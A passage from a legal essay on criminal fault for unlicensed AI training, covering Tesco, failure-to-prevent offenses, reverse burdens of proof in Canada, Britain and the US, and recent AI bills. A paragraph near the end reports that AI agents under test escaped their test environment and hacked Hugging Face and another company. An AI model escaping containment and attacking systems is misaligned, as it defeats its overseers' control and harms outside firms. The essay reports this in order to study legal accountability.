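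The judgment leaves companies less room to escape liability than critics feared. Lord Reid warned magistrates against accepting a "paper scheme" that is enforced half-heartedly. Viscount Dilhorne added that hiring a competent manager is not enough if the company never checks that he is doing the work. He thought the defendant in an earlier case, who had gone months without making sure his secretary was checking a driver's records, would have had difficulty proving due diligence. Tesco won largely because the magistrates made generous findings about its system. Another court might have asked why nobody had noticed that Clement was not keeping his record book up to date, although an inspector who came once a week could easily have missed a gap of a few days.

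An AI developer could use the Tesco defense if the manager of one of its data centers signed a false compute report. The developer would have to show that senior people had set up checks on such reports and made sure staff carried them out. The defense would probably fail if the false report came from an executive whom the board had told to run all training as she saw fit, because a court could treat her as the company itself.

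Unfair-trading rules have since replaced the law on misleading prices under which Tesco was tried, but the words "all reasonable precautions" and "all due diligence" still appear in the Food Safety Act and elsewhere.

### Failure to prevent and the Skansen case

Failure-to-prevent offenses avoid much of the argument over who counts as the company, because the wrongdoer's rank does not matter. The organization is guilty if an associated person, such as an employee or agent, commits the underlying crime in the circumstances the statute describes, unless the organization proves that it had the required procedures. For Horder, these offenses also describe the company's wrong more accurately. If a board did nothing to stop bribery, it is more accurate to say that the company failed to prevent bribery than that it paid the bribe itself.

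The fraud offense, in force since September 1, 2025, applies only to large organizations, unlike the bribery offense. A large organization is one that meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. Horder objects that a small, fast-growing company can commit a massive fraud. A similar size limit in an AI licensing statute would raise the same problem, since a young company with few staff could rent enough computing power to pass the licensing threshold.

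The wrongdoer's motive also matters. Horder gives the example of a bank's financial adviser who tricks a customer into investing in the adviser's own firm. The bank is not guilty of failing to prevent fraud, because the adviser was not trying to benefit the bank or its clients. A similar limit in an AI statute would protect a developer whose engineer secretly used the developer's chips to train a model for a rival.

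The first jury to decide a contested adequate-procedures defense convicted Skansen Interiors, a London office refurbishment firm with about thirty employees. Its managing director had paid bribes to a project manager at another company to win contracts worth about £6 million. A new chief executive became suspicious, stopped a further payment, began an internal investigation and reported the matter to the authorities. Prosecutors charged Skansen under section 7 of the Bribery Act.

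In *R. v. Skansen Interiors Ltd* (2018), the company argued that a small firm working from one open-plan office did not need elaborate procedures. Its policies required honesty, its contracts prohibited bribery, and more than one person had to approve payments. The prosecution replied that Skansen had done nothing specific when the Bribery Act came into force. It had no compliance officer and no records showing that staff had read its policies. The jury convicted. By then the company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment.

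The case cannot set a minimum standard for small firms, because juries do not give reasons and a verdict is not a precedent. It does suggest that general rules about honesty are a weak defense to a specific offense. Skansen's report to the authorities helped to expose the bribery, but the defense in section 7 depends on the procedures the company had when the bribery happened. Under a clause worded like section 7, promptly reporting an illegal training run would not give an AI developer a defense if it had no system for checking its runs against its license.

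### Senior managers' crimes since June 2026

A new British rule on corporate crime has no procedures defense. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, an organization "also commits the offence" if a senior manager commits an offense while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organizing the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in deciding how that is done. Parliament introduced the rule for economic crimes in 2023, and the 2026 Act extended it to every offense. The rule supplements the older directing-mind test.

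Clement would probably still fall outside the rule. In discussing the definition, the Law Commission said that the manager of a single store would not usually qualify unless the store was a substantial part of the business. It gave the example of a company that publishes two newspapers, where the senior management of each could be covered. Horder asks why the answer should change if the company owns many local papers and each editor does the same job. A developer could ask the same about its data center managers. On the Commission's approach, the head of a data center would probably be a senior manager if the developer had two centers, but might not be if it had twelve.

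Horder's larger objection is that a company can be convicted of intentionally committing a crime even if its board sincerely forbade that crime and enforced the ban. He fears this will tempt companies to cover up senior managers' offenses. In Mondaq's *Corporate criminal liability*, a practitioner responding to the Law Commission took it as self-evident that any wider rule should include a due-diligence defense. The case for the new rule is that prosecutors had found it very hard to convict large organizations when they had to prove that someone at the very top was involved.

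Without a defense, a careful company has to rely mainly on prosecutors' discretion. Pinsent Masons' *UK businesses face higher risks under extension to corporate criminal liability rules* (2026) notes that prosecutors' guidance treats a "genuinely proactive and effective" compliance program as a reason not to charge a company, and that a program can also reduce the sentence. This protects a company less than a defense would, because a prosecutor may still charge it. In the spring of 2026, Pinsent Masons' *Corporate criminal attribution for UK senior managers* (2026) reported that nobody had yet prosecuted a company under the 2023 Act, so there is little experience of how prosecutors will use this discretion.

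### Section 250 and an AI offense with a defense

Suppose Parliament enacts the model AI offense and adds that it is a defense "for the person charged" to prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A developer's head of training, who reports to the chief executive, ignores a warning that the software is undercounting a training run's operations, and the run passes 10^26 without a license. The board had installed good controls and checked them regularly.

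If prosecutors charge the company directly, it can use the Tesco defense and could well be acquitted. It would argue that the head of training was "another person" because she answered to a superior, and that the people above her had taken all reasonable care.

Prosecutors could instead use section 250. They would first show that the head of training committed the offense by directing an unlicensed run without taking reasonable care, then argue that the company committed it too. The section does not specify whether the company could still avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care itself.

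The company's best argument is that the AI statute gives the defense to the person charged, and the company is now a person charged with that offense. Section 250 contains no procedures defense, but it does not abolish defenses in other statutes. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *The UK Crime & Policing Act 2026* (2026) advises companies to consider the statutory defenses to each offense when assessing their risks under the new rule.

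Lord Diplock's speech in *Tesco* also helps the company. He read "the commission of the offence" in the 1968 Act to mean the stage at which the prosecution has proved the basic facts but the accused may still have a defense. If "commits" has the same meaning in section 250, the head of training's offense establishes the basic facts against the company, which can still raise its defense.

The prosecution would answer that only the head of training's care counts, and she took none. Section 250 makes only one exception, for certain conduct abroad, and Parliament wanted to stop companies from escaping liability on the ground that the manager at fault was not senior enough. If the board's care excused the company for her carelessness, much of the Tesco rule would return.

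The company seems to have the better argument on the statute's wording, but a court could reasonably accept either side's. Parliament could remove the doubt by stating in the AI statute that an organization charged through section 250 may use the defense, and by specifying whose care it must prove. Other cases are simpler. If a junior engineer caused the unlicensed run, section 250 would not apply, and the company could use the Tesco defense. If the head of training had taken all reasonable care and proved it, then on the ordinary meaning of the words she would have committed no offense that could be attributed to the company.

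Parliament might also create a more serious offense of *knowingly* training without a license, with no due-diligence defense. Section 250 would make that offense much easier to prove against a large developer, because prosecutors would no longer need to show that a director knew. If the head of training knew, the company would be guilty, even if she had hidden the run from the board.

Where the training took place could matter too. If all the conduct happened abroad, section 250 would make the company guilty only if the AI offense would have applied to the company had it done the same things there itself. So if a developer with a London office carried out an entire unlicensed run in another country, it would not be guilty under section 250 unless Parliament had written the AI offense to cover training abroad.

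## When the accused may be made to prove care

The presumption of innocence requires the state to prove guilt, and a court with a reasonable doubt must acquit. A reverse legal burden departs from that rule because it may require the court to convict despite such a doubt.

The Canadian Charter, the European Convention on Human Rights and the United States Constitution all protect the presumption of innocence, but courts applying each have let legislatures place some burdens on the accused. Much depends on what the accused has to prove. In England, a defendant who claims to have had a license must normally prove it, as the Court of Appeal held in *R. v. Edwards* (1975), a case about selling alcohol. This is easy for a license holder, who can produce the document. It is much harder to prove that a company took all reasonable care over months of training a model. Courts are also less willing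 to accept a reverse burden when the accused could spend years in prison.

### Prison without fault in British Columbia

British Columbia made it an offense to drive while prohibited from driving or with a suspended license. Its statute declared this an absolute liability offense, so a driver who did not know about the suspension was still guilty. A first conviction carried seven days to six months in prison.

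In *Reference Re Section 94(2) of the Motor Vehicle Act (B.C.)* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that absolute liability violates section 7 of the Charter when combined with imprisonment, though not in itself. Section 7 lets the state take away a person's liberty only in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice." The court held that a law offends those principles if it can convict someone who "has not really done anything wrong," as quoted in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Section 94 BC Vehicle Act Reference*.

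Section 1 of the Charter permits reasonable limits on rights, but Justice Lamer thought that administrative convenience could justify this violation only in exceptional conditions such as war, natural disasters or epidemics. A government that considered frontier AI that dangerous might invoke the exception, but it would have trouble explaining how a permanent licensing system for an industry resembled an emergency measure.

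The court considered the same driving offense again in 1994, after the province had removed the words "absolute liability." In *R. v. Pontes (P.)*, it said that any provincial regulatory offense with a possible prison term must allow a due-diligence defense. A majority still classed the driving offense as an absolute-liability offense, but upheld it because another provincial statute ruled out prison for such offenses. A Canadian legislature could therefore probably allow careful AI developers to be convicted of unlicensed training if the only penalty were a fine.

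### Wholesale Travel and the five-year maximum

The 1985 ruling established that an accused who faces prison must have a defense of reasonable care, but it did not settle whether the accused could be required to prove that care was taken. The court answered that question in *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore* (1991), a case about a travel company's advertisements.

Prosecutors charged the company with five counts of false or misleading advertising under the federal Competition Act. The more serious form of the charge carried a maximum of five years in prison and a fine of any amount. The Act gave a defense to an accused who "establishes" that the advertisement resulted from an error and that the accused took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The trial judge held the provisions unconstitutional and dismissed the charges before hearing any evidence. A company cannot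 go to prison, but the Supreme Court let this one challenge the provisions because they also applied to individuals.

The judges agreed that Parliament could punish negligence with prison. According to *Les défis du droit pénal de l'environnement* (Robert, 1993), they all declined to hold that the constitution requires more blameworthy states of mind for heavier penalties. Lamer, by then Chief Justice, left it to the legislature to grade offenses that way. He accepted that a few offenses might need proof of a guilty mind because of their penalty or stigma, but he did not think false advertising was one of them.

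They also agreed to strike down two further conditions on the defense, which required an advertiser to take reasonable steps to notify the people affected by its error and to do so promptly. The court regarded this as absolute liability in effect, because a company that had been entirely careful before the advertisement appeared would lose its defense if it was slow to publish a correction.

Drafters of AI licensing laws could easily repeat this mistake by giving the due-diligence defense only to developers that report an overrun within, say, 72 hours. A developer that took all reasonable care but reported on the fifth day would then be guilty of unlicensed training, and its officers could face prison. Making late reporting a separate offense with its own penalty would be safer.

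The court upheld the reverse burden by five votes to four, although seven of the nine judges found that it infringed the presumption of innocence. Justices Cory and L'Heureux-Dubé saw no infringement, because they thought the presumption meant something different in a regulatory case. Justices Iacobucci, Gonthier and Stevenson found an infringement but considered it justified under section 1. The other four judges found the infringement unjustified.

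To justify an infringement, the government must satisfy the test from *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The government's objective must be important enough to override a right. The means must be rationally connected to that objective, impair the right as little as possible, and have effects proportionate to the objective. Every judge in *Wholesale Travel* who applied the test accepted the objective of convicting careless advertisers despite the difficulty of proving carelessness. They disagreed over whether Parliament could have achieved it with a lighter burden on the accused.

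Lamer C.J. thought that once the prosecution had proved the false advertisement, the law could presume negligence unless the accused pointed to evidence that raised a reasonable doubt. Iacobucci J. replied that the prosecution would then have to prove facts that usually only the accused knew. Lamer C.J. also thought the effects of the legal burden were disproportionate, writing that "sending the innocent to jail is too high a price," and suggested that Parliament could keep the burden if it removed prison as a penalty. La Forest J. agreed with him in substance and relied on the five-year maximum sentence.

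The dissent has the stronger argument about alternatives. Libman, an Ontario judge, wrote *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?* about twenty years after the judgment. He reports one critic's complaint that there was no evidence of prosecutors struggling to get convictions when the accused bore only an evidential burden. The Supreme Court also held in 1999 that investigators could get search warrants for evidence about due diligence, which narrows the gap between what the accused knows and what the prosecution can find out.

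In an AI case the gap might be narrower still. A cloud company would have its own records of the computing it had sold, and investigators could seize the developer's logs and messages. But Iacobucci J.'s argument would keep some force, because those records might not show why an engineer had trusted one figure over another, or whether anyone had carried out a test described in the files.

### A fatal fall and the cases that followed

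The Ontario Court of Appeal had meanwhile applied reasoning like the dissent's to workplace safety, in a case Kehoe (1991) recounts in *Ellis Don and Strict Liability for Provincial Offences*. An elevator installer removed a protective barrier on the thirteenth floor of a building under construction and stepped onto a wooden structure inside the shaft. Its temporary supports could not hold him, and he fell to his death. Ontario charged the general contractor, Ellis-Don, under a safety statute that then allowed up to twelve months in prison. The contractor could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken every precaution reasonable in the circumstances.

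The Court of Appeal held in 1990 that the contractor needed only to raise a reasonable doubt about its precautions. Kehoe, who worked for Ontario's Attorney General but wrote in his own name, accused the judges of mechanically applying criminal law principles to a statute meant to keep workers safe. He thought false advertising was much closer to an ordinary crime, since it involves dishonesty and had been in the Criminal Code until the 1960s.

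The Supreme Court heard and allowed the prosecution's appeal in *Her Majesty the Queen v. Ellis-Don Limited, et al* on March 31, 1992, according to its docket. In 2009, a witness told a House of Commons committee that this ruling and two others were brief, unanimous decisions that followed *Wholesale Travel* (testimony published on openparliament.ca). One of the other two, *R. v. Martin*, concerned the export of goods on a government control list. It is the closest of these cases to an AI licensing crime, because exporting such goods without a permit is a crime.

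The later rulings make the reverse burden more secure than a five-to-four vote suggests. But the court gave such short reasons in them that it did not answer Lamer C.J.'s objections. Libman thinks strict liability offenses that carry prison terms remain open to challenge, particularly since legislatures have kept raising the penalties. Ontario's Securities Act, for example, allows fines of up to $5 million and prison terms of up to five years less a day.

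Parliament later abandoned the advertising offense that the majority had upheld, replacing it with a civil procedure and a crime that requires knowledge or recklessness. Libman takes this to show that a government can police advertising without making the accused prove innocence under threat of prison. He would keep the reverse burden where the prosecutor seeks only a fine, but he would require a prosecutor seeking prison to announce it beforehand and prove a guilty mind.

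### Whether AI developers accept the terms

Cory J. defended the reverse burden partly with what he called the licensing justification. He argued that people who choose to enter a regulated field take on a responsibility toward the public and must accept the consequences, including the duty to show that they met the standard of care. He added that regulation protects people who are too vulnerable to protect themselves. Iacobucci J. also used the licensing justification when he weighed the burden against its benefits.

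The argument fits a frontier developer well in one respect, because performing 10^26 operations is a deliberate and expensive decision. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and cost roughly $140 million. A company spending that much on a single model can afford lawyers and engineers to find out what the law requires. Its position is similar to that of the people in the American cases Cory J. cited, who dealt in hand grenades and corrosive acids and whom the courts expected to know that such things were regulated.

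That reasoning weakens as the threshold falls. On the same assumptions, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million and 10^23 about $140,000. At a threshold of 10^23, the law would cover university laboratories and small firms, some of which might not realize it.

The licensing argument also applies awkwardly to a defendant whose offense is having no license. A licensed developer that breaks a condition of its license has accepted the licensing system, but the company in the earlier example planned to stop at 8 × 10^25 operations so that it would not need a license. Cory J. would presumably answer that the company chose to work close to the threshold and should have watched its count carefully. That answer is persuasive for a company at 80 percent of the limit, but much less so for one that planned to stop at 20 percent.

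A more serious difficulty is that the argument works best for companies, but only people can go to prison. The company chose to enter the field, takes the profits and controls the records. An engineer in charge of one training run may have done little more than accept a job, and may lose access to the company's files after leaving. Libman describes a related proposal by Clayton Ruby and Kenneth Jull, critics of *Wholesale Travel*. The prosecution would have to prove guilt fully when it sought prison, and the reverse burden would remain for corporate defendants and other cases without prison.

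The argument is partly circular, even for companies. Someone who enters a field agrees at most to obey its lawful rules, and the court had to decide whether a reverse burden was lawful. The licensing justification is a good reason to expect developers to keep records and explain their conduct, but a weaker reason to imprison someone who may have done everything right.

### The European test and its British applications

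Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence. The European Court of Human Rights set out the basic test in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). Amosi Salabiaku went to a Paris airport to collect a parcel he expected to contain food. He took away a padlocked trunk that had ten kilograms of cannabis under a false bottom. French customs law presumed that anyone in possession of smuggled goods was responsible for them. The French appeal court gave him the benefit of the doubt on the ordinary drug charge but convicted him of the customs offense, so he still had to pay 100,000 francs.

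The Strasbourg court found no violation. It said that states must keep such presumptions "within reasonable limits which take into account the importance of what is at stake" and preserve the rights of the defense. French courts had let defendants escape conviction by showing that they could not have avoided the offense, and the judges in Salabiaku's case had examined the evidence instead of convicting him automatically.

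British courts have had to apply this rather loose test since the Human Rights Act 1998 took effect. If a statute puts too heavy a burden on the accused, section 3 of the Act requires the court to read the statute compatibly with the Convention where possible. In practice, a judge can do this by reading a legal burden as an evidential one. The maximum penalties below are those that applied at the time.

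| Case | Offense and maximum penalty | What the defense involved | Burden the court accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R. v. Lambert* (2001) | Possessing cocaine with intent to supply; life in prison | The accused did not know or suspect, and had no reason to suspect, that he had drugs | Evidential |
| *Davies v. Health and Safety Executive* (2002) | Failing to protect people affected by a business; an unlimited fine | It was not reasonably practicable to do more | Legal |
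| *R. v. Johnstone* (2003) | Unauthorized use of a trademark; ten years | The accused reasonably believed that the use was not an infringement | Legal |
| *Sheldrake v. DPP* (2004) | Being in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit; three months | There was no likelihood of driving while over the limit | Legal |
| *Attorney General's Reference No. 4 of 2002* (2004) | Belonging to a banned terrorist organization; ten years | The organization was not banned when the accused joined, and the accused took no part in it afterwards | Evidential |

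Steven Lambert had a bag containing two kilograms of cocaine and said he thought it held scrap jewelry. Most of the Law Lords considered it unacceptable for a jury to convict him, with a possible life sentence, while thinking that he might be telling the truth. (He lost his appeal anyway, because his trial took place before the Human Rights Act came into force.)

The two cases with a ten-year maximum show that the penalty alone does not decide whether a reverse burden is justified. In *Johnstone*, Lord Nicholls reasoned that traders in branded goods know about counterfeits and can be expected to be careful. A trader also knows why he thought his goods were genuine, while prosecutors would struggle to trace suppliers who had good reason not to cooperate. But Lord Nicholls also said that the more serious the possible punishment, the more compelling the reasons for a reverse burden must be.

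In the terrorism case, the Lords reached the opposite result by three votes to two. Lord Bingham pointed out that someone could be guilty of the offense after joining a lawful organization and doing nothing blameworthy. It would be almost impossible for him to prove that he had taken no part in its activities after the ban, since terrorist organizations do not keep minutes he could show to a court. The driver in *Sheldrake*, which the Lords decided together with that case, had only to give evidence about his own plans and circumstances.

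*Davies* is the closest British case to the AI offense. A reversing vehicle had crushed a man working for a plant-hire business, and the owner challenged the rule that he had to prove he had done everything reasonably practicable to prevent it. The Court of Appeal upheld the rule, reasoning that the owner had chosen to run a business with known risks, could best show what precautions he had taken, and did not face prison. Parliament has since added prison terms of up to two years for such offenses, so the last reason no longer applies to them.

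Together, the cases give a court three things to consider: how serious the consequences are, who has access to the evidence, and how hard it would be for the accused to prove the defense. The last two would weigh against an AI developer because, unlike a former member of a terrorist group, it has logs, invoices and test reports, or at least should have. Its lawyers would do better to stress the punishment and the fact that, as in *Lambert*, the defense covers nearly everything that separates a guilty defendant from an innocent one, since training a large model is ordinary commercial work.

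### Knowledge and responsible officers in the United States

American law puts few constitutional limits on reverse burdens. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the defendant faced a possible life sentence for murder. New York reduced murder to manslaughter if the accused proved that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule by five votes to three. The prosecution must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, but the legislature may create a separate defense and require the accused to prove it.

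The court warned that there were limits, since a legislature could otherwise relabel most of a crime as a defense, but it has not made those limits strict. Ten years later, in *Martin v. Ohio*, it allowed a state to make a woman charged with aggravated murder prove that she had acted in self-defense. Congress could probably write a due-diligence defense into an AI statute and require the accused to prove it without violating the Constitution.

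Congress runs a greater risk if it leaves the required state of mind out of a federal criminal statute, because American courts usually presume that the prosecution must prove one. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the police found a rifle that someone had modified to fire automatically. Harold Staples had not registered it as a machine gun and said that it had never fired automatically for him. The offense carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute did not specify what he had to know. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution must prove he knew the features that made the rifle a machine gun. It relied on the long tradition of lawful gun ownership and the severity of the penalty, and doubted that a crime punishable so heavily belonged with public welfare offenses.

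A developer with a faulty counter would argue, as Staples did, that it did not know the fact that made its conduct unlawful, in this case that its training run used enough operations to require a license. Prosecutors would reply that an enormous training run is more like a crate of hand grenades than an ordinary rifle. With ten years in prison at stake, the developer would have a good chance of winning.

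*Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned a crime that depends on lacking permission. The federal drug statute makes it a crime, "except as authorized," to knowingly or intentionally distribute controlled drugs. The basic offense carried up to twenty years in prison. Doctors may prescribe these drugs in the course of proper medical practice. Lower courts disagreed about whether the knowledge requirement applied to the lack of authorization. The Supreme Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of being authorized, the prosecution must prove that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorized or intended it to be. Courts could read an AI statute the same way if it punished anyone who "knowingly trains a model, except as authorized by a license."

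Courts have been much tougher on company officers under the food and drug laws. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a drug company shipped mislabeled and adulterated products. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, of a misdemeanor with a maximum of one year in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four without proof that he knew about the shipments, because he had a responsible share in the business that produced them. Cory J. cited the case in *Wholesale Travel*, and his language about responsibility to the public closely resembles the Court's.

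In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and found them again months later. Park testified that he had asked about the problem and had learned that a vice president was dealing with it. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250. The Court upheld the conviction because Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so.

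The court recognized only one defense, that the officer was powerless to prevent the violation. This is narrower than Canada's due-diligence defense, because an officer who took every reasonable step might still have had the power to do more. But American law puts a lighter burden on the officer than Canadian law does. The officer need only produce evidence of powerlessness, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

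The responsible-officer rule seems harmless when the penalty is a $250 fine, but it became more controversial when a court sentenced two egg-company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, to three months each in prison after a salmonella outbreak. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the sentences two to one. The judges in the majority thought the men had at least been negligent, so the case does not clearly establish that an officer who took all reasonable care could go to prison.

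Executive Order 14294, which President Trump signed on May 9, 2025, discourages offenses of this kind in federal regulations that carry criminal penalties. It states that offenses without a fault element are "generally disfavored." Agencies had to list their criminal regulations and the state of mind each one requires. They also had to publish policies on when to refer cases for prosecution, with factors such as the harm done and whether the person knew the conduct was unlawful. New regulations that create crimes without a fault element must go through extra White House review.

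The order is probably still in force in October 2026, but a president can revoke or rewrite it without Congress, so its status needs checking before anyone relies on it. It cannot override a crime that Congress creates. It could matter if Congress let an agency set the compute threshold by regulation, because the agency would have to defend not requiring the prosecution to prove any state of mind. The order also excludes the enforcement of laws related to national security or defense, and a government could well treat AI licensing laws that way.

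### How much punishment each system would probably allow

No court in these systems has ruled on an AI licensing crime, so what follows is inferred from the cases above. It assumes a statute that expressly requires the accused to prove that they took all reasonable care.

In Canada, the statute could probably carry fines of any reasonable size for companies and up to five years in prison for individuals. The court accepted a five-year maximum in *Wholesale Travel* by one vote. A maximum of ten or twenty years would strengthen the argument that unlicensed training is a true crime and give the court a reason to reconsider whether the reverse burden is proportionate.

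British courts would probably accept a legal burden on the accused to prove care if the penalties were large fines and up to two years in prison. *Johnstone* suggests that they might accept it even with a ten-year maximum, if the offense applied only to well-equipped developers with full access to the evidence. But the result in the terrorism case makes any maximum of that length risky, and a court would probably not accept the burden if the accused faced life in prison.

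In the United States, Congress could probably attach a long prison term to the offense if it wrote the defense clearly, since *Patterson* upheld a law that made the accused prove a defense in a murder case. Without a written defense, prosecutors would have the best chance of avoiding a requirement to prove knowledge if the maximum sentence were about one year. If the maximum were longer, courts would likely require that proof.

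If a legislature went too far, the consequences would also differ by country. A Canadian court could strike out the words that place the burden on the accused, as the Ontario Court of Appeal did in *Wholesale Travel* before the Supreme Court reversed it. A British court could read "prove" as requiring only some evidence. In both countries, prosecutors could still win a conviction by proving that the developer had been careless. Proof of carelessness would not be enough in the United States if a court read a knowledge requirement into a statute that did not mention a mental state.

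## Writing the AI offense: the choices and the arguments over them

Legislators in Canada and the United States have drafted at least four bills that would punish developers of advanced AI. None has become law, and each treats fault differently.

### The fault terms in four bills

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on January 6, 2025, while it was still in a House of Commons committee, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). The Library of Parliament's summary says people responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks, keep records, publish descriptions and report material harm. They would not have needed a license. Section 30, reproduced in Deeth Williams Wall's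 *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm's mark-up of the bill, would have made it an offense to breach those duties.

The 2024 U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616, would have let developers train models freely but required them to test each model and notify a new Department of Commerce office before releasing it. The office could have forbidden the release. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and other material on request. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since it was referred to a committee in September 2025. The fourth bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 (H.R. 10538).

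| Provision | Prohibited act | State of mind the government must prove | Penalty | Due-diligence defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA, section 30 | Breaching the duties above, or obstructing or misleading officials | None stated | Company: up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Individual: a fine | Yes, if the accused proves it |
| AIDA, sections 38 to 40 | Using illegally obtained personal information; releasing a system that causes serious harm; releasing one to defraud the public | Knowledge or belief for the first, knowledge or recklessness for the second, intent for the third | Company: up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Individual: a fine, up to five years less a day in prison, or both | None stated |
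| 2024 Senate bill, crime | Deploying a model that the office has prohibited | Knowledge | Up to 10 years in prison | None stated |
| 2024 Senate bill, civil fine | Any failure to comply | None stated | Up to $1 million a day | None stated |
| 2025 Senate bill | Staying out of the program, or deploying a system while out of it | None stated | At least $1 million a day | None stated |
| 2026 bill | Breaking its bans and authorization rules | Recklessness, according to Tom's Guide | Individual: up to 20 years in prison | None reported |

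AIDA would have reserved prison for people who acted knowingly, recklessly or with intent to defraud, while careless developers would have faced only fines. This split fits the Canadian cases well, because judges there have objected most to a reverse burden when the accused could go to prison.

Under section 30, the prosecution could convict a company by proving that an employee or agent had committed the offense, unless the company established that this happened without its "knowledge or consent." The drafters may have meant only that the prosecution would then have to prove the company's own offense in some other way. But a company could have argued that its leaders' ignorance was a complete defense, however careless they had been. A licensing statute based on section 30 should drop that exception or require the company to prove due diligence as well.

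Prosecutors would have had less trouble proving that a developer acted "knowingly" under the 2024 bill than they usually do in regulatory cases. The office could prohibit a model only after reviewing it and notifying the developer, so a developer that released the model anyway, for which the bill threatened ten years in prison, could hardly claim ignorance. As worded, however, the bill let the office start a review only after the developer gave notice that it planned to deploy. A developer that released its model without giving notice would have violated no prohibition and so committed no crime under the bill. It would have faced only civil fines for failing to give notice.

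The 2025 bill sets a minimum fine but no maximum. A developer that stayed out of the program for 30 days would owe at least $30 million, even if it honestly and reasonably believed that its system was below the threshold. Under the 2024 bill, officials could have set a small fine for a careful developer. The 2025 bill also leaves unclear whether its fine is civil or criminal. A court that treated the fine as criminal might require proof of knowledge, as the Supreme Court did in *Staples*.

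The 2026 bill is the closest of the four to a licensing crime. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies but does not specify a state of mind. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to people who break the law recklessly, whether they are certain company decisionmakers or individuals unaffiliated with a company. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit assets. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that employees could face ten-year bans from the industry.

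The sponsors compare these prison terms with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison fits the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence better than licensing, because the bill offers no license to build a superintelligence, while a developer could lawfully train an advanced model once the new department had authorized it. Yet according to the summary, the maximum sentence is 20 years for violating either the permanent ban or the temporary pause on advanced development.

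The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported in September that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, after the midterm elections, Wilkins reported that it was gaining support as Democrats prepared to take control, though it was unclear whether the party's moderates would back it. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

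### A proposed crime of failing to prevent harm by AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other company. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues that no criminal offense squarely covers what happened. A person who did the same would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person, and the usual rules for convicting a company require a human who acted with a guilty mind.

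Slabe proposes a new corporate offense modeled on the British crime of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set level, and that the accused company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use. The company would avoid conviction if it proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. He describes this as a negligence offense in substance, with the burden of persuasion reversed.

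Slabe considers a simpler reform by the scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own, much as American law treats an employee's. He objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt. Courts would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which may be difficult to prove.

A fully licensed developer could commit Slabe's offense, but only after its system had done serious harm. A licensing crime would let the authorities act before anyone was hurt. It should also be easier to prove, because the prosecution would have to count operations rather than trace the harm to a particular system.

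Slabe would not insist on a defense for every AI offense. He accepts that regulatory law may punish a missed reporting deadline, or the release of a model without a required audit, regardless of state of mind, which he calls strict liability in the American sense. Training without a license looks a lot like those breaches. His main reasons for a defense are that convicting a careful company weakens the condemnation a conviction is meant to express and deters useful work. Both reasons matter much more when the penalty is severe. On his reasoning, a legislature could probably omit the defense if the penalty were a modest fine, but not if the penalty threatened a developer's business.

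### The case for the middle category and the objections to it

Slabe defends the reverse burden in his proposal by saying that "the onus sits where the evidence sits." Canadian judges accepted the same argument for regulatory offenses.

That argument is weaker when a statute also gives officials access to the evidence. The 2025 Senate bill would entitle the government to detailed information about a system's training. AIDA would have let a minister demand records and order an audit at the developer's expense. According to Wilkins, the 2026 bill would give the new department complete access to a developer's data centers and digital infrastructure. An agency with that access could count the operations itself, so a legislature could no longer claim that only the developer knew what had happened.

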